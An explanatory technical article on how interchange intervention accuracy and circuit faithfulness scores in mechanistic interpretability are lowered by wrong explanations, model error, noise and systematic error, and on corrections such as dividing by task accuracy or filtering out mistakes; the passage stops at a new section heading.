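# Correcting mechanistic faithfulness scores for model error and measurement unreliability

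## Faithfulness scores and what can lower them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers explain a network's behaviour by proposing which internal parts or variables produce it and how they fit together. These explanations need testing because a network can reach the same answers by many routes. The usual test is an intervention, in which researchers change something inside the network while it runs and check whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. A faithfulness score summarises many such checks in one number, with 1 meaning complete agreement.

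A score below 1 is harder to interpret because the explanation may be wrong, the network may have made mistakes on the task, or the measurement may be inaccurate. Researchers have proposed several corrections for the last two causes but have not agreed on any. They also disagree about the uncorrected scores. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) find no consensus on how to measure whether a high-level explanation is valid. They tested more than thirty measures on ten systems with known explanations, and only measures that intervene on the system reliably distinguished valid explanations from broken ones.

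### Swapping the insides of two runs

For example, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, gave the 7-billion-parameter language model Alpaca two prices and an amount, and told it to say "Yes" if the amount lies between the prices and "No" otherwise. If the prices are 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, the right answer is "Yes" for 3.50 and "No" for 9.50. Alpaca answers 85% of such prompts correctly.

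Wu and colleagues wrote down four candidate explanations of how Alpaca does this. Each is a high-level causal model, which is a small algorithm written as a set of variables with a rule for computing each variable from the ones before it. Their "Left and Right Boundary" model has two true-or-false variables between input and output. One records whether the amount is above the lower bound, the other whether it is below the upper bound, and the output is "Yes" when both are true. The "Mid-point Distance" model instead finds the middle of the bracket and outputs "Yes" when the amount lies within half a bracket's width of it. All four models solve the task perfectly and differ only in their intermediate computations, so comparing their outputs with the correct answers cannot settle which of them, if any, describes Alpaca.

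An interchange intervention tests that middle part using two inputs, a base and a source. In one example, the base has bounds of 2.00 and 6.00 and an amount of 4.00, so both variables are true and the answer is "Yes". The source has bounds of 3.00 and 8.00 and an amount of 9.00, which is above both bounds, so the answer is "No". If we run the causal model on the base but give the upper-bound variable its value from the source, that variable becomes false and the output changes to "No". If we give the lower-bound variable its source value instead, the output stays "Yes", because that variable is true for both inputs.

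The researcher then makes the same swap in the network. They run the network on the source and record the internal values at the place where, according to the explanation, it stores the variable. They then run it on the base, overwrite the values at that place with the recorded ones, and let the remaining layers finish. For the upper-bound variable, the output should now be "No". The lower-bound swap is more informative in this example because the explanation predicts "Yes", whereas the swap would produce "No" if the chosen place merely carried the network's final answer.

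The "place" can be a set of directions in a layer's activation vector rather than a group of neurons. Wu and colleagues used gradient descent to learn which directions to swap, and they repeated the search across many token positions and seven layers.

Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of these swaps after which the network's output matches the output of the causal model. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, write it as an average over pairs of inputs. In slightly simplified notation:

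$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D} \mathbf{1}\left[\,N_{Z\leftarrow Z(s)}(b) = H_{X\leftarrow X(s)}(b)\,\right]$$

Here D is the set of test pairs, each with a base input b and a source input s. N is the network, H is the causal model, X is a variable in H, and Z is the part of N that is supposed to hold X. The subscript on N means that Z is set to the value it has on s, and the subscript on H means the same for X. The bracket equals 1 when the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise.

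At the best position and layer, the "Left and Right Boundary" model reached an IIA of 0.86, and a simpler version with only the lower-bound variable reached 0.90. "Mid-point Distance" reached only 0.70, and a model that keeps the whole bracket as one variable reached 0.72. Wu and colleagues concluded that Alpaca checks the boundaries. The ranking is persuasive, but it doesn't explain why the "Left and Right Boundary" model fell 0.14 short of a perfect score.

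### Keeping a few parts and replacing the rest

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) distinguishes two families of claim. The first, to which IIA belongs, is that a simpler model behaves as the network does under matching interventions. The second concerns the effects of particular components and includes much of the work on circuits. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that supposedly suffices for a behaviour. For the price task, it might consist of the connections that carry the two bounds to the amount, those that make the comparison, and those that turn the result into a word.

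Circuit faithfulness is how much of the full model's behaviour remains when researchers leave the circuit alone and replace everything else. They usually express it as a fraction. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) illustrates the test with a grammatical task. A language model that has read "The keys on the cabinet" should continue with "are". All connections outside the circuit are given the values they have on "The key on the cabinet", which calls for "is". If the model still prefers "are", the circuit is faithful on that example. The paper looked for small circuits, containing 1–2% of the network's 32,491 connections.

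The replacement values come from one of three main sources:

- Resampling replacement takes them from a run on another prompt.
- Mean replacement uses their average over many prompts.
- Zero replacement sets them to zero.

Zero is the simplest replacement value but also the most arbitrary. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that nothing makes zero neutral for a component. Resampling and mean replacement remove only what varies across prompts. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) re-tested a well-known circuit in the small language model GPT-2. The circuit's discoverers had credited it with 87% of the full model's performance. Resampling gave lower scores than the mean, and replacing single connections gave higher scores than replacing whole components, with a median well over 100% in one version. These settings are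 part of the protocol because they change what the experiment measures, so results under different settings belong in separate columns.

### Four causes of the same 0.80

Suppose a researcher tests the "Left and Right Boundary" explanation with 100 interchange interventions on the upper-bound variable, and 80 come out as predicted, so the IIA is 0.80. Each of the following invented networks would produce this score.

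**A wrong explanation** can lower the score even when the network answers every prompt correctly. Suppose the place that is said to hold the upper-bound variable actually holds the finished answer. Often this makes no difference, but it does when the base amount is above its lower bound and the source amount is below its own lower bound. For example, the earlier base has an amount of 4.00 and bounds of 2.00 and 6.00, and a source might have an amount of 1.00 and bounds of 5.00 and 9.00. The source amount is below its upper bound, so the explanation predicts that the output stays "Yes". But the swap brings in the source's finished answer, and the network outputs "No". Twenty of the 100 pairs are of this type.

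**Model error** can lower the score even when the explanation has the right variables in the right places. Here, the network wrongly treats amounts up to 50 cents above the upper bound as inside the range. With a source amount of 8.20 and an upper bound of 8.00, the causal model sets its variable to false, while the network passes on "true". This mismatch changes the output in 20 pairs. The network was already wrong about those source prompts before the intervention.

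**Measurement noise** is the part of the variation that averages out over repeated measurements. It can lower the score even when the explanation is right and the network's preferred answer is always right. For example, if a researcher records one word drawn at random from the network's output probabilities after each swap, and the preferred word comes up four times in five, about 80 of 100 swaps will match the explanation's prediction. If the researcher instead draws fifty words per swap and records the most common one, practically all 100 will match.

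**Systematic error** lowers the score here even though the explanation and the network are both right and the researcher records the preferred word. In 20 pairs, the copied values and the values around them form a combination that never occurs in an ordinary run, and the later layers output the wrong word. The same 20 pairs fail on every repetition, so averaging the repetitions does not remove the error.

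Researchers can identify the slack comparison by measuring task accuracy, the share of unmodified prompts that the network answers correctly, and can identify the random draws by repeating the experiment. Neither measurement distinguishes a wrong explanation from a systematic error, because in both cases the network is accurate and the same pairs keep failing. To tell those two apart, researchers have to look at which pairs fail or change the intervention.

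Real experiments contain all four causes in unknown proportions, but some come close to a pure case. Pîslar and colleagues trained GPT-2 to add three numbers without error. In the middle layers, every causal model they tried, except a trivial one that holds only the total, still fell short of a perfect IIA, and model error cannot explain the shortfall. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, trained the same kind of network to work out whether "(A and B) or C" is true, and kept only the inputs it got right. An explanation that placed the final answer at a certain early location scored about 0.78. Swaps worked between inputs on which "A and B" had the same truth value and tended to fail between inputs on which it differed, so the location apparently held C alone. If A, B and C are each true half the time and the location holds only C, a swap should fail when the two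 inputs differ on "A and B" (a chance of 0.375) and C is false in the source (0.5). That is 19% of pairs, which gives an expected IIA of 0.81, close to the observed score.

Noise is less obvious, because a network usually gives the same output whenever it runs on the same input with the same intervention. But the score is still an estimate from a limited sample of inputs and interventions, as Asiaee points out. By the cautious formula in that paper, an IIA from 100 swaps has a 95% margin of error of about 0.14 either way, and a margin of 0.05 takes roughly 740 swaps. Circuit scores have the same problem. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that two scores of one unchanged circuit can differ by 2.8 to 7.5 percentage points on sequence completion, and by more on some other tasks, when only the sample of test prompts changes. One reason is that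 the effect of a single component varies strongly from input to input, as Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) found in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*.

This sampling noise can raise a score as easily as lower it, depending on which pairs are sampled. It does not change the score of a perfect explanation of a perfect network, because every pair succeeds. In the invented case, by contrast, the random draws affect the recorded answers, which lowers the expected agreement even when the explanation is exactly right.

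Experiments on circuits provide direct evidence of systematic error. Changing everything outside a circuit gives the components inside it unfamiliar inputs, an effect that Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call context distortion in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*. They compared pairs of equally large circuits and counted how often the circuit with the better faithfulness score reproduced the model's answers less well on new prompts. On a task of completing year spans, this happened in 4.4% of pairs under resampling and 53.4% under zero replacement. When they restored selected signals from the intact model in 100 persistent cases of this misranking, the ranking reversed in 96.

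Systematic error can also raise a score. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compared swapping a learned direction with swapping the entire internal state that contains it. On a movie-review task, swapping the direction alone moved a small model's answer three times as far as swapping the entire state. The effects of the parts add up approximately to the effect of the whole, so the rest of the state must have moved the answer in the opposite direction. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed the training objective from maximizing the effect to matching the effect the network itself produces. An inflated score like this can hide a wrong explanation, and a correction that only raises scores will not detect the inflation.

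### The right answer or the network's answer

Whether model error lowers a faithfulness score depends on which answer the explanation is supposed to predict, the correct answer to the task or the answer the network actually gives. The two are the same when the network makes no mistakes.

The four causal models for the price task use the correct answer as their target, so Alpaca's mistakes mostly lower the explanation's score. If the target is the network's own answer, the explanation has to predict those mistakes, and a good enough explanation isn't marked down for them. For the network with the slack comparison, a causal model with the same 50-cent tolerance in its upper-bound variable would match all 100 swaps, even though the network still gave wrong answers. More generally, Wu and colleagues note that IIA can reach 100% on an imperfect network if the causal model explains the errors.

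Circuit researchers face the same choice. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) observe that researchers have used "faithfulness" for two goals: finding the parts that help a model perform a task, and finding all the parts that affect its behaviour, including those that hurt performance. They measure each goal separately. Geng and colleagues use the intact model's answers, including its mistakes, as the standard on all but one of their tasks.

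*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a circuit's agreement with the correct answer can differ from its agreement with the model. The main task gives GPT-2 a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" and counts "Mary" as correct. Under mean replacement, four circuits, one found by hand and three by automated methods, agreed with the full model on 97.3–99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 11.4–41.7% of those it got wrong. Such a circuit does very well when judged by correct answers, and may even outperform the model, but it is a poor account of what the model does when it fails. This mismatch barely affects an overall average. In one of the paper's test sets, the model made 225 mistakes on 26,000 prompts, and the hand-made circuit failed to reproduce 86% of them, which lowered its total agreement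 by about 0.7 percentage points.

Many studies avoid the choice by discarding the prompts that the network gets wrong, as *MIB* does for all of its causal-variable tasks. When studies keep those prompts, the score reflects the network's accuracy as well as the quality of the explanation, which is most a problem when comparing networks. Suppose one explanation scores an IIA of 0.86 on a network that is right 95% of the time, and another scores 0.68 on a network that is right 70% of the time, both with the correct answer as the target. The first explanation scores 18 points higher, but it is 9 points below its network's accuracy, while the second is only 2 points below, so it is unclear from the raw scores which explanation is better.

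## Dividing interchange intervention accuracy by task accuracy

A simple correction is to divide each IIA by the network's task accuracy. For the two networks just described, this gives 0.86 / 0.95 = 0.91 and 0.68 / 0.70 = 0.97, so the explanation with the lower raw score now scores higher. The reasoning is that if a network gives the correct answer only 70% of the time, even a perfect explanation can match it only about 70% of the time. Task accuracy is then the maximum possible IIA, and the ratio measures how close the explanation comes to it.

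Whether task accuracy is the ceiling on interchange intervention accuracy depends on which inputs the network gets wrong, where in the network the mistakes arise, and how the researcher found where to swap activations. Dividing by task accuracy goes back to the Alpaca study by Wu and colleagues, which also contains some of the best evidence against it.

### The Alpaca scores with and without scaling

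Wu and colleagues wanted a task that Alpaca does well, so that there would be a behaviour to explain. Alpaca made errors when the two bounds were very close together or very far apart, so they kept the bounds 2.50 to 7.50 dollars apart. The task accuracy of 0.85 is an average over more than 300 samples of 1,000 prompts, so it has almost no sampling noise.

They learned which directions to swap using Boundless DAS, a version of distributed alignment search (DAS) that rotates the activation vector and also learns how many of the rotated directions to use. Each search produces an alignment between a variable and a set of directions. Each run used 20,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples. They ran every search from three random starting points and kept the run with the highest IIA, so the four scores given earlier are the best across runs, layers and positions.

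The scaling appears in their heatmaps, which show the IIA at each layer and position. The colour of a cell depends on where its IIA lies between a lower bound L and the task accuracy A:

$$S = \frac{\mathrm{IIA} - L}{A - L}$$

With L = 0, this is the plain ratio. Wu and colleagues scaled only the colours and printed the raw IIAs, so the normalized scores in the table are calculated from their published numbers.

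The caption of the main heatmaps names two lower bounds. One is the score of a dummy classifier that always predicts the most frequent label. The other is the IIA of a random rotation, which swaps random directions instead of learned ones. The random rotation scores about 0.50 for the two boundary models and about 0.60 for the other two. The paper gives only one score for the dummy classifier, 0.66, which comes from a test on a different network, so the last column is just an illustration.

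| Causal model | Highest IIA | L = 0 (plain ratio) | L = 0.50 for all | L = random rotation (0.50 or 0.60) | L = 0.66 for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left Boundary | 0.90 | 1.06 | 1.14 | 1.14 | 1.26 |
| Left and Right Boundary | 0.86 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.05 |
| Mid-point Distance | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| Bracket Identity | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.32 |

The two boundary models score above 1 in every column. The other two look nearly right by the plain ratio but poor by the random-rotation baseline, even though both measures use the same network, swaps and raw scores. Someone who saw only the 0.85 for "Bracket Identity" might mistake that model for a good explanation with a few flaws.

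The reason becomes clear if we look at how far a score falls short of 1:

$$1 - S = \frac{A - \mathrm{IIA}}{A - L}$$

The numerator is the gap between task accuracy and IIA, which is 0.15 for "Mid-point Distance" and doesn't depend on the lower bound, L. The denominator is the range between the two bounds, which shrinks from 0.85 to 0.35 to 0.25 as L rises from 0 to 0.50 to 0.60. The same gap is therefore 18%, 43% or 60% of the range. If IIA is above task accuracy, the gap is negative, and raising L moves the score further above 1.

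Dividing by a narrow range also magnifies noise. With 1,000 test examples, an IIA of 0.70 has a 95% margin of error of about 0.03. The margin is still about 0.03 in the plain ratio, but it grows to 0.11 after dividing by a range of 0.25. The two wrong explanations' normalized scores of 0.40 and 0.48 are therefore statistically indistinguishable, as were their raw scores of 0.70 and 0.72.

### Why random swaps score 0.50 or 0.60

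A random rotation can score well above zero even if its swaps do nothing. Suppose the network keeps giving its ordinary answer to the base input. On a yes/no task, that answer matches the explanation's prediction in two situations: the explanation predicts no change and the network was right, or the explanation predicts a change and the network was wrong. If the explanation predicts no change in a share q of the pairs, and mistakes are equally common in both groups, then

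$$\mathrm{IIA}_{\text{no effect}} = qA + (1-q)(1-A)$$

With A = 0.85, a baseline of 0.50 corresponds to q = 0.50, and a baseline of 0.60 to q = 0.64. Wu and colleagues also attribute the higher baselines to how often the intervention should flip the original label. Part of the 0.72 for "Bracket Identity" is therefore due to the mix of test pairs.

Researchers can remove this difference when they build the test set. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) asked language models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. They compared four sets of candidate variables, and for each set, half of the interventions should change the answer and half should not. With q = 0.5, the formula gives a chance level of 0.5 for every set, whatever the accuracy is. Balancing the pairs is simpler than correcting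 for unequal baselines afterwards with the formula for S or an agreement statistic such as kappa.

### When task accuracy is a ceiling

The upper bound needs a closer look too. Suppose the explanation is right, the place is right, and the swap has no side effects. After the swap, the network should behave as it would on an ordinary prompt with the new combination of variable values, including any mistakes it makes on such prompts. The highest attainable IIA is then the network's accuracy averaged over the combinations that the swaps produce, whereas task accuracy averages over the combinations in the original prompts:

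$$\mathrm{IIA}_{\max} = \sum_v r_v\,a_v \qquad\qquad A = \sum_v p_v\,a_v$$

Here v is a combination of variable values, a is the network's accuracy on v, r is the share of swaps that produce v, and p is the share of original prompts that have v. The two averages agree if the network is equally accurate on every combination, or if the swaps produce each combination as often as the prompts do. Otherwise they can differ.

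For example, a hypothetical network might be right on 95% of the prompts whose answer is "No" and on 75% of those whose answer is "Yes". If both answers are equally common, its task accuracy is 0.85. But if three quarters of the swaps should produce "No", a perfect explanation can reach 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.90. The plain ratio would then be 1.06, the same as for "Left Boundary", just because more of the swaps should produce "No". The paper doesn't give Alpaca's accuracy on each answer, so this is only a possible reason for the "Left Boundary" score. Accuracy does vary within a task. Sasaki and colleagues found that it was high when two quantities differed a lot and fell sharply when they were close.

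Task accuracy gives no information about some of the combinations that swaps produce. For example, a base might have an amount of 1.00 and bounds of 2.00 and 6.00, and a source an amount of 9.00 and bounds of 3.00 and 8.00. Swapping the upper-bound variable gives the network an amount that is both below its lower bound and above its upper bound. The causal model still outputs "No" for this combination, but no ordinary prompt describes such an amount.

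It also matters whether the network's mistakes affect one variable or several. A swap combines variables from two prompts, so mistakes on either prompt can spoil the result. Consider two networks that both have a task accuracy of 0.85 and always answer wrongly if one of the two boundary variables is wrong:

- In one network, each variable is wrong on 7.8% of prompts, independently of the other. The chance that both are right is 0.922² = 0.85, whether the variables come from one prompt or from two. Task accuracy is the correct ceiling.
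- In the other network, a misread amount spoils both variables on 15% of prompts. A swap succeeds only if the network read the amount correctly on both prompts, which happens in 0.85² = 0.72 of pairs. A perfect explanation scores 0.72 here, and dividing by task accuracy gives 0.85.

The second result has the same raw score and the same ratio as "Bracket Identity", which Wu and colleagues rejected. Their rejection is still well supported, because the boundary models did much better on the same network. But we can't tell from a ratio of 0.85 alone whether an explanation is wrong or perfect.

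A swap can also repair a mistake instead of carrying it over. For example, the earlier network that accepts amounts up to 50 cents above the upper bound wrongly answers "Yes" for an amount of 6.20 and bounds of 2.00 and 6.00. If the source has an amount of 9.00 and an upper bound of 8.00, its upper-bound variable is correctly false. Swapping that value into the base changes the answer to "No", so the pair counts as a success even though the network was wrong about the base. Wu and colleagues note that IIA can occasionally exceed task accuracy because the intervention puts the model "in a better state".

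Dividing by task accuracy assumes that the explanation predicts correct answers. An explanation that also predicts the network's mistakes can score up to 1 before any division. If it scores 0.90 on a network that is right 85% of the time, it fails on a tenth of the swaps, but dividing gives 1.06 and hides those failures. A perfect explanation of this kind would have a plain ratio of 1.18.

Finally, the inflation that Tanyel and Ayvaz found in learned directions can also raise the IIA. They measured this at the last internal state before the output. Copying that entire state from source to base makes the network give its own answer to the source, so the success rate is exactly its accuracy on the source inputs. The median rate was between 0.93 and 0.97 in each model. A single direction learned by ordinary DAS, whose training objective keeps rewarding larger effects, reached 0.96 to 1.00. When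 they trained the direction to match the size of the network's own effect, the success rate was 0.86 to 0.94. Of the 1,103 cases in which ordinary DAS had a larger effect than the entire state, it was also significantly more accurate in 555 and significantly less accurate in 13. A score above the network's accuracy can therefore come from the training objective, in which case it is weak evidence about the explanation.

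### Choosing the best place and the best run

Reporting only the best of several runs can also lift the score above the ceiling. Wu and colleagues kept the best of three runs because gradient descent can get stuck in a poor solution, and they wanted to know how good an alignment could be. This is sensible if the runs really differ in quality, but part of the difference between their scores is sampling noise, so the highest score tends to overstate how good its run was.

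To estimate the effect roughly, suppose several alignments all have a true IIA of 0.85, and we test each on a separate sample of 1,000 examples. The standard error of each score is about 0.011. The best of three will score 0.86 on average, and the best of 21 (three runs at each of seven layers) will score 0.87. The alignment that scored 0.86 for "Left and Right Boundary" could thus have a true IIA at or slightly below task accuracy. The 0.90 for "Left Boundary" is more than four standard errors above 0.85, too far for chance alone to explain, even in a search over many positions.

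Dividing by task accuracy worsens the inflation from selecting the highest score, because it compares the maximum of many noisy scores with an average over more than 300,000 prompts. The lower bound did not go through the same selection either. If selection adds 0.02 to an interchange intervention accuracy, it adds about 0.06 to the normalized score when the bounds are 0.35 apart.

A re-run of another experiment suggests that the choice of layer can matter much more than this. In 2024, Tigges and colleagues reported a sentiment direction that, at its best layer, moved a model's output 109.8% as far as swapping the entire internal state would. Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the experiment with the original code and obtained 114.7%, with a 95% interval of 85.0% to 137.4% that accounts for the choice of layer. The apparent excess over 100% was therefore well within the uncertainty. Some of that uncertainty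 comes from differences between training runs and from measuring the size of an effect, which is noisier than a success rate.

Researchers can avoid most of this bias by choosing the place and the run on one set of pairs and reporting the IIA on another. They can also report typical scores next to the best ones. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) gives the maximum over ten runs together with the mean and its 95% confidence interval.

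### Separating right and wrong answers

In several of the Alpaca experiments, IIA closely follows task accuracy. When Wu and colleagues retrained the "Left Boundary" alignment with the bounds fixed at 5.49 and 8.49 dollars, accuracy and the highest IIA were both 0.94. When they kept that alignment and changed the bounds to 2.51 and 5.51 dollars, both were 0.95. They also ran two tests on "Left and Right Boundary", one with irrelevant sentences before the prompt and one that asked for "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No". In both tests, accuracy was 0.84 and the highest IIA was 0.83.

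These results look like good support for a ceiling, but they also show that the correction can change a conclusion. For "Left Boundary", fixing the bounds raised the IIA from 0.90 to 0.94, so the explanation fits better by that measure. But accuracy rose more, so the explanation fits worse by the plain ratio, which fell from 1.06 to 1.00.

Wu and colleagues also tested the link to accuracy more directly by evaluating "Left and Right Boundary" separately on examples that Alpaca gets right and on 1,000 examples that it gets wrong. Leaving out Alpaca's mistakes raised the score only from 0.86 to 0.88, a difference within the sampling error of two tests of this size. If the mistakes explained the shortfall from a perfect score, the score should have risen to nearly 1. Most of the shortfall must therefore have another cause, such as a flaw in the explanation, a poor alignment, or side effects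 of the swaps.

| Examples | Task accuracy | Highest IIA | Plain ratio | Score with L = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.85 | 0.86 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Only those Alpaca gets right | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Only those Alpaca gets wrong | 0.00 | 0.71 | undefined | −0.42 |

Dividing by task accuracy and leaving out the network's mistakes are both meant to correct for model error, but here they give different results. The ratio of 1.01 implies that model error accounts for the explanation's whole shortfall from a perfect score. The filtered score of 0.88 means that the explanation fails on about one swap in eight, even though the network makes no mistakes on the original examples. The filtered score is more believable because it comes from an experiment without the mistakes, while the ratio depends on an assumption about how much they lower the score. However, filtering also changes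 the mix of inputs.

On the examples that Alpaca gets wrong, task accuracy is zero by construction, so dividing by it is undefined. Rescaling with a lower bound of 0.50 doesn't help, because the upper bound falls below the lower one and a higher IIA gives a lower score. The IIA on these examples was still 0.71, partly because the task has only two answers. If a swap does nothing, the network repeats its wrong answer, which counts as a match whenever the explanation predicts that the correct answer should flip. That happens in half of the pairs if the test set is balanced. The rest of the 0.71 could come from swaps that correct the network's mistakes. Wu and colleagues suggest that Alpaca uses the same mechanism on these examples and only narrowly misses the right answer. The heatmap for the wrong answers supports this. It correlates at 0.84 with the original one, so swaps tend to work in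 the same places.

Mistakes and failed swaps are related on individual inputs. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, used swaps to predict whether a model's answer is correct, on five tasks including the price task. They copied the relevant variable from a new prompt into runs on prompts that the model had already answered correctly, and measured how strongly the model still gave its answer to the new prompt. When it gave that answer less strongly, the answer was more likely to be wrong. On unfamiliar kinds of prompts, this method improved the average AUC-ROC, a measure of how well a score separates correct from incorrect answers, by 13.84% over earlier methods. But the method only ranks answers by how likely they are to be correct, while dividing by task accuracy requires that mistakes lower the IIA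 in exact proportion, which is a much stricter relation.

### High scores on networks that cannot do the task

Task accuracy is not a strict ceiling on IIA, since a network that cannot do the task can still have an IIA well above zero. Wu and colleagues trained alignments at the first layer of a randomly initialized network with the same architecture as Alpaca, LLaMA-7B. The network's task accuracy was close to 0%, but its IIA ranged from 0% to 69%, depending on the token.

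The top score is less impressive next to the dummy classifier's 66%. Some alignments found directions that shift the network's output towards "yes" or "no" without distinguishing between the two. Wu and colleagues could also find directions that shift it towards "dog" and "give". A rotation of Alpaca's 4,096-dimensional activation vectors has 16.8 million parameters, which gives the search much freedom to exploit accidental structure. The random network's IIA dropped to 0% on all the robustness checks, such as changed bounds and added sentences, and when Wu and colleagues applied the alignment to another random network. On Alpaca, the IIA stayed within 0.01 of task accuracy on the same kinds of checks.

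If the random network were right on 1% of prompts, dividing its IIA of 0.69 by its accuracy would give an absurd ratio of 69. The correction inflates scores most for the least capable networks, where a high IIA is also most suspicious.

More flexible alignments make this worse. Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation with non-linear functions and obtained an IIA of over 80% on a small network with random weights. The network's task was to decide whether two pairs of vectors are the same in that both match or neither does. They also tested Pythia language models on naming the recipient in sentences where one of two people gives something to the other. Models with 31 million and 70 million parameters fail to learn this task, but both reached a perfect IIA with random weights and a lower one after full training.

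In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the IIA of a linear alignment (a rotation) roughly followed task accuracy during training, while that of the most flexible non-linear alignment was nearly perfect from the start. But Sutter and colleagues report that linear alignments sometimes score above the network's accuracy, and suggest that they too may "learn the task". New inputs revealed the problem, as they did with the random LLaMA network, because the non-linear alignment failed on test sentences that shared no names with the training sentences. Testing an alignment on new inputs is therefore a better safeguard than any choice of divisor.

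### Later practice

Dividing IIA by task accuracy still seems rare. Recent studies usually report the plain share of successful swaps. Examples are the MIB benchmark by Mueller and colleagues and the work by Huang and colleagues, who reuse the price task. *PLOT* (2026), which proposes another way to find where a network stores a variable, also uses the plain share and warns that a high IIA does not prove an exact match between explanation and network.

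Sasaki and colleagues do not divide IIA by task accuracy either, although their models make many mistakes on close comparisons. They found that crude cues, such as which of the two numbers is larger regardless of the unit, predict the models' preferences well, including many of the mistakes. But the causal model in their interchange interventions adds up the exact differences in number and unit, which always gives the correct answer, so the models' mistakes can still lower the IIA.

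Researchers who correct for model error tend to exclude the inputs the model gets wrong. Li and colleagues did this to separate failures of interpretation from ordinary task failures. Their network was 99.7% accurate on the logic task, so dividing by task accuracy would have changed almost nothing there. Atticus Geiger and Thomas Icard worked on both this study and the Alpaca study, so some of the people who introduced the scaling have since excluded errors instead.

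Researchers now use task accuracy mainly for informal comparison with IIA. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) treats an IIA of about 4% as a failure to find any relevant structure because it is far below task performance. Sutter and colleagues likewise compare IIA with the network's accuracy without interventions, but do not divide by it. Comparison is safer than division because the gap between 4% and near-perfect accuracy supports the same conclusion under any reasonable ceiling.

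The most similar recent proposal uses a different divisor. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend comparing a learned direction with a swap of the entire internal state at the same place, and suggest that benchmarks could divide by the swap's score. The swap involves no training and measures what the network itself passes on from that place. Its accuracy can differ greatly from the learned direction's. The learned direction had a larger effect than the swap at 16,489 places inside the networks. At 8,800 of these, it was also significantly more accurate, with a median accuracy of 0.33 compared with 0.16 for the swap.

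This divisor works when the explanation predicts that the network will give its answer to the source. It doesn't suit a test in which one variable should change and the others should stay the same, because swapping the entire state changes all of them. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that swapping the entire state fails completely on one such benchmark. The price task has the same problem, because the swap can bring in the source's finished answer where the explanation predicts no change.

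## Leaving out the model's mistakes, or predicting them

Instead of dividing by task accuracy, researchers can score an explanation only on inputs the network answers correctly, or require the explanation to predict the wrong answers as well. The second option keeps all the inputs but needs a more detailed explanation, which may simply memorize the errors.

### Which answers have to be correct

An interchange intervention uses a base input and a source input, and a filter can check whether the model answers one or both correctly. In the causal-variable track of the MIB benchmark, Mueller and colleagues drop an example if the model gives a wrong answer to the base input or any of its source inputs. Li and colleagues also check both, drawing bases and sources from the same pool of inputs the model answered correctly.

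Circuit studies can be less strict about the altered prompt than about the original. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) looked for circuits that close parentheses in computer code. They required the model to answer each original prompt correctly. For the altered prompt, the model only had to prefer the new answer to the old one, and they relaxed even this rule when it would have left no prompts.

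The number of prompts a filter discards also depends on what counts as correct. In the task about who received the apple, Llama-3.1 8B gives the right name for 71% of prompts when it can continue with any word, so the filter discards 29%. When it only has to choose between the two names, it is right for 100% of prompts and the filter discards none.

Even a strict filter can let internal mistakes through. In the price task, the answer is "No" for any amount below the lower bound, whatever value the network computes for the upper-bound variable. If that value is wrong, the prompt still passes the filter, and a swap can carry the mistake into another prompt. This may be one reason leaving out Alpaca's mistakes barely raised the IIA.

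### How many pairs remain

If a researcher draws the base and the source independently, a network with task accuracy *A* answers both correctly in a fraction *A*² of pairs. At an accuracy of 0.9, keeping only these pairs leaves 810 out of 1,000, and the 95% margin of error around an IIA of 0.80 is 0.03. At an accuracy of 0.4, it leaves 160, and the margin is 0.06. When a program generates the prompts, researchers can produce more until enough pass, as Rai and colleagues did, but they can't do this with a fixed set of exam questions.

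In MIB's multiple-choice tasks, each source is an altered version of its base, so mistakes on the two are probably related. The benchmark's published accuracies still set lower and upper limits on the share of pairs that can pass. The lower limit assumes that mistakes on bases and sources overlap as little as possible, and the upper limit assumes that they overlap as much as possible.

| Questions and alteration | Model | Base correct | Source correct | Both correct |
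|---|---|---|---|---|
| School science, options moved and relettered | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.78–0.85 |
| School science, options moved and relettered | Gemma-2 2B | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.34–0.55 |
| Colours of objects, options relettered | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.82–0.90 |
| Colours of objects, options relettered | Gemma-2 2B | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Colours of objects, options relettered | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

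Qwen answers all the original colour questions correctly, but gets only 52% right when the options have random letters instead of A to D. The filter therefore removes nearly half of these pairs, far more than Qwen's accuracy on the original questions would suggest.

### Easier inputs and lucky answers

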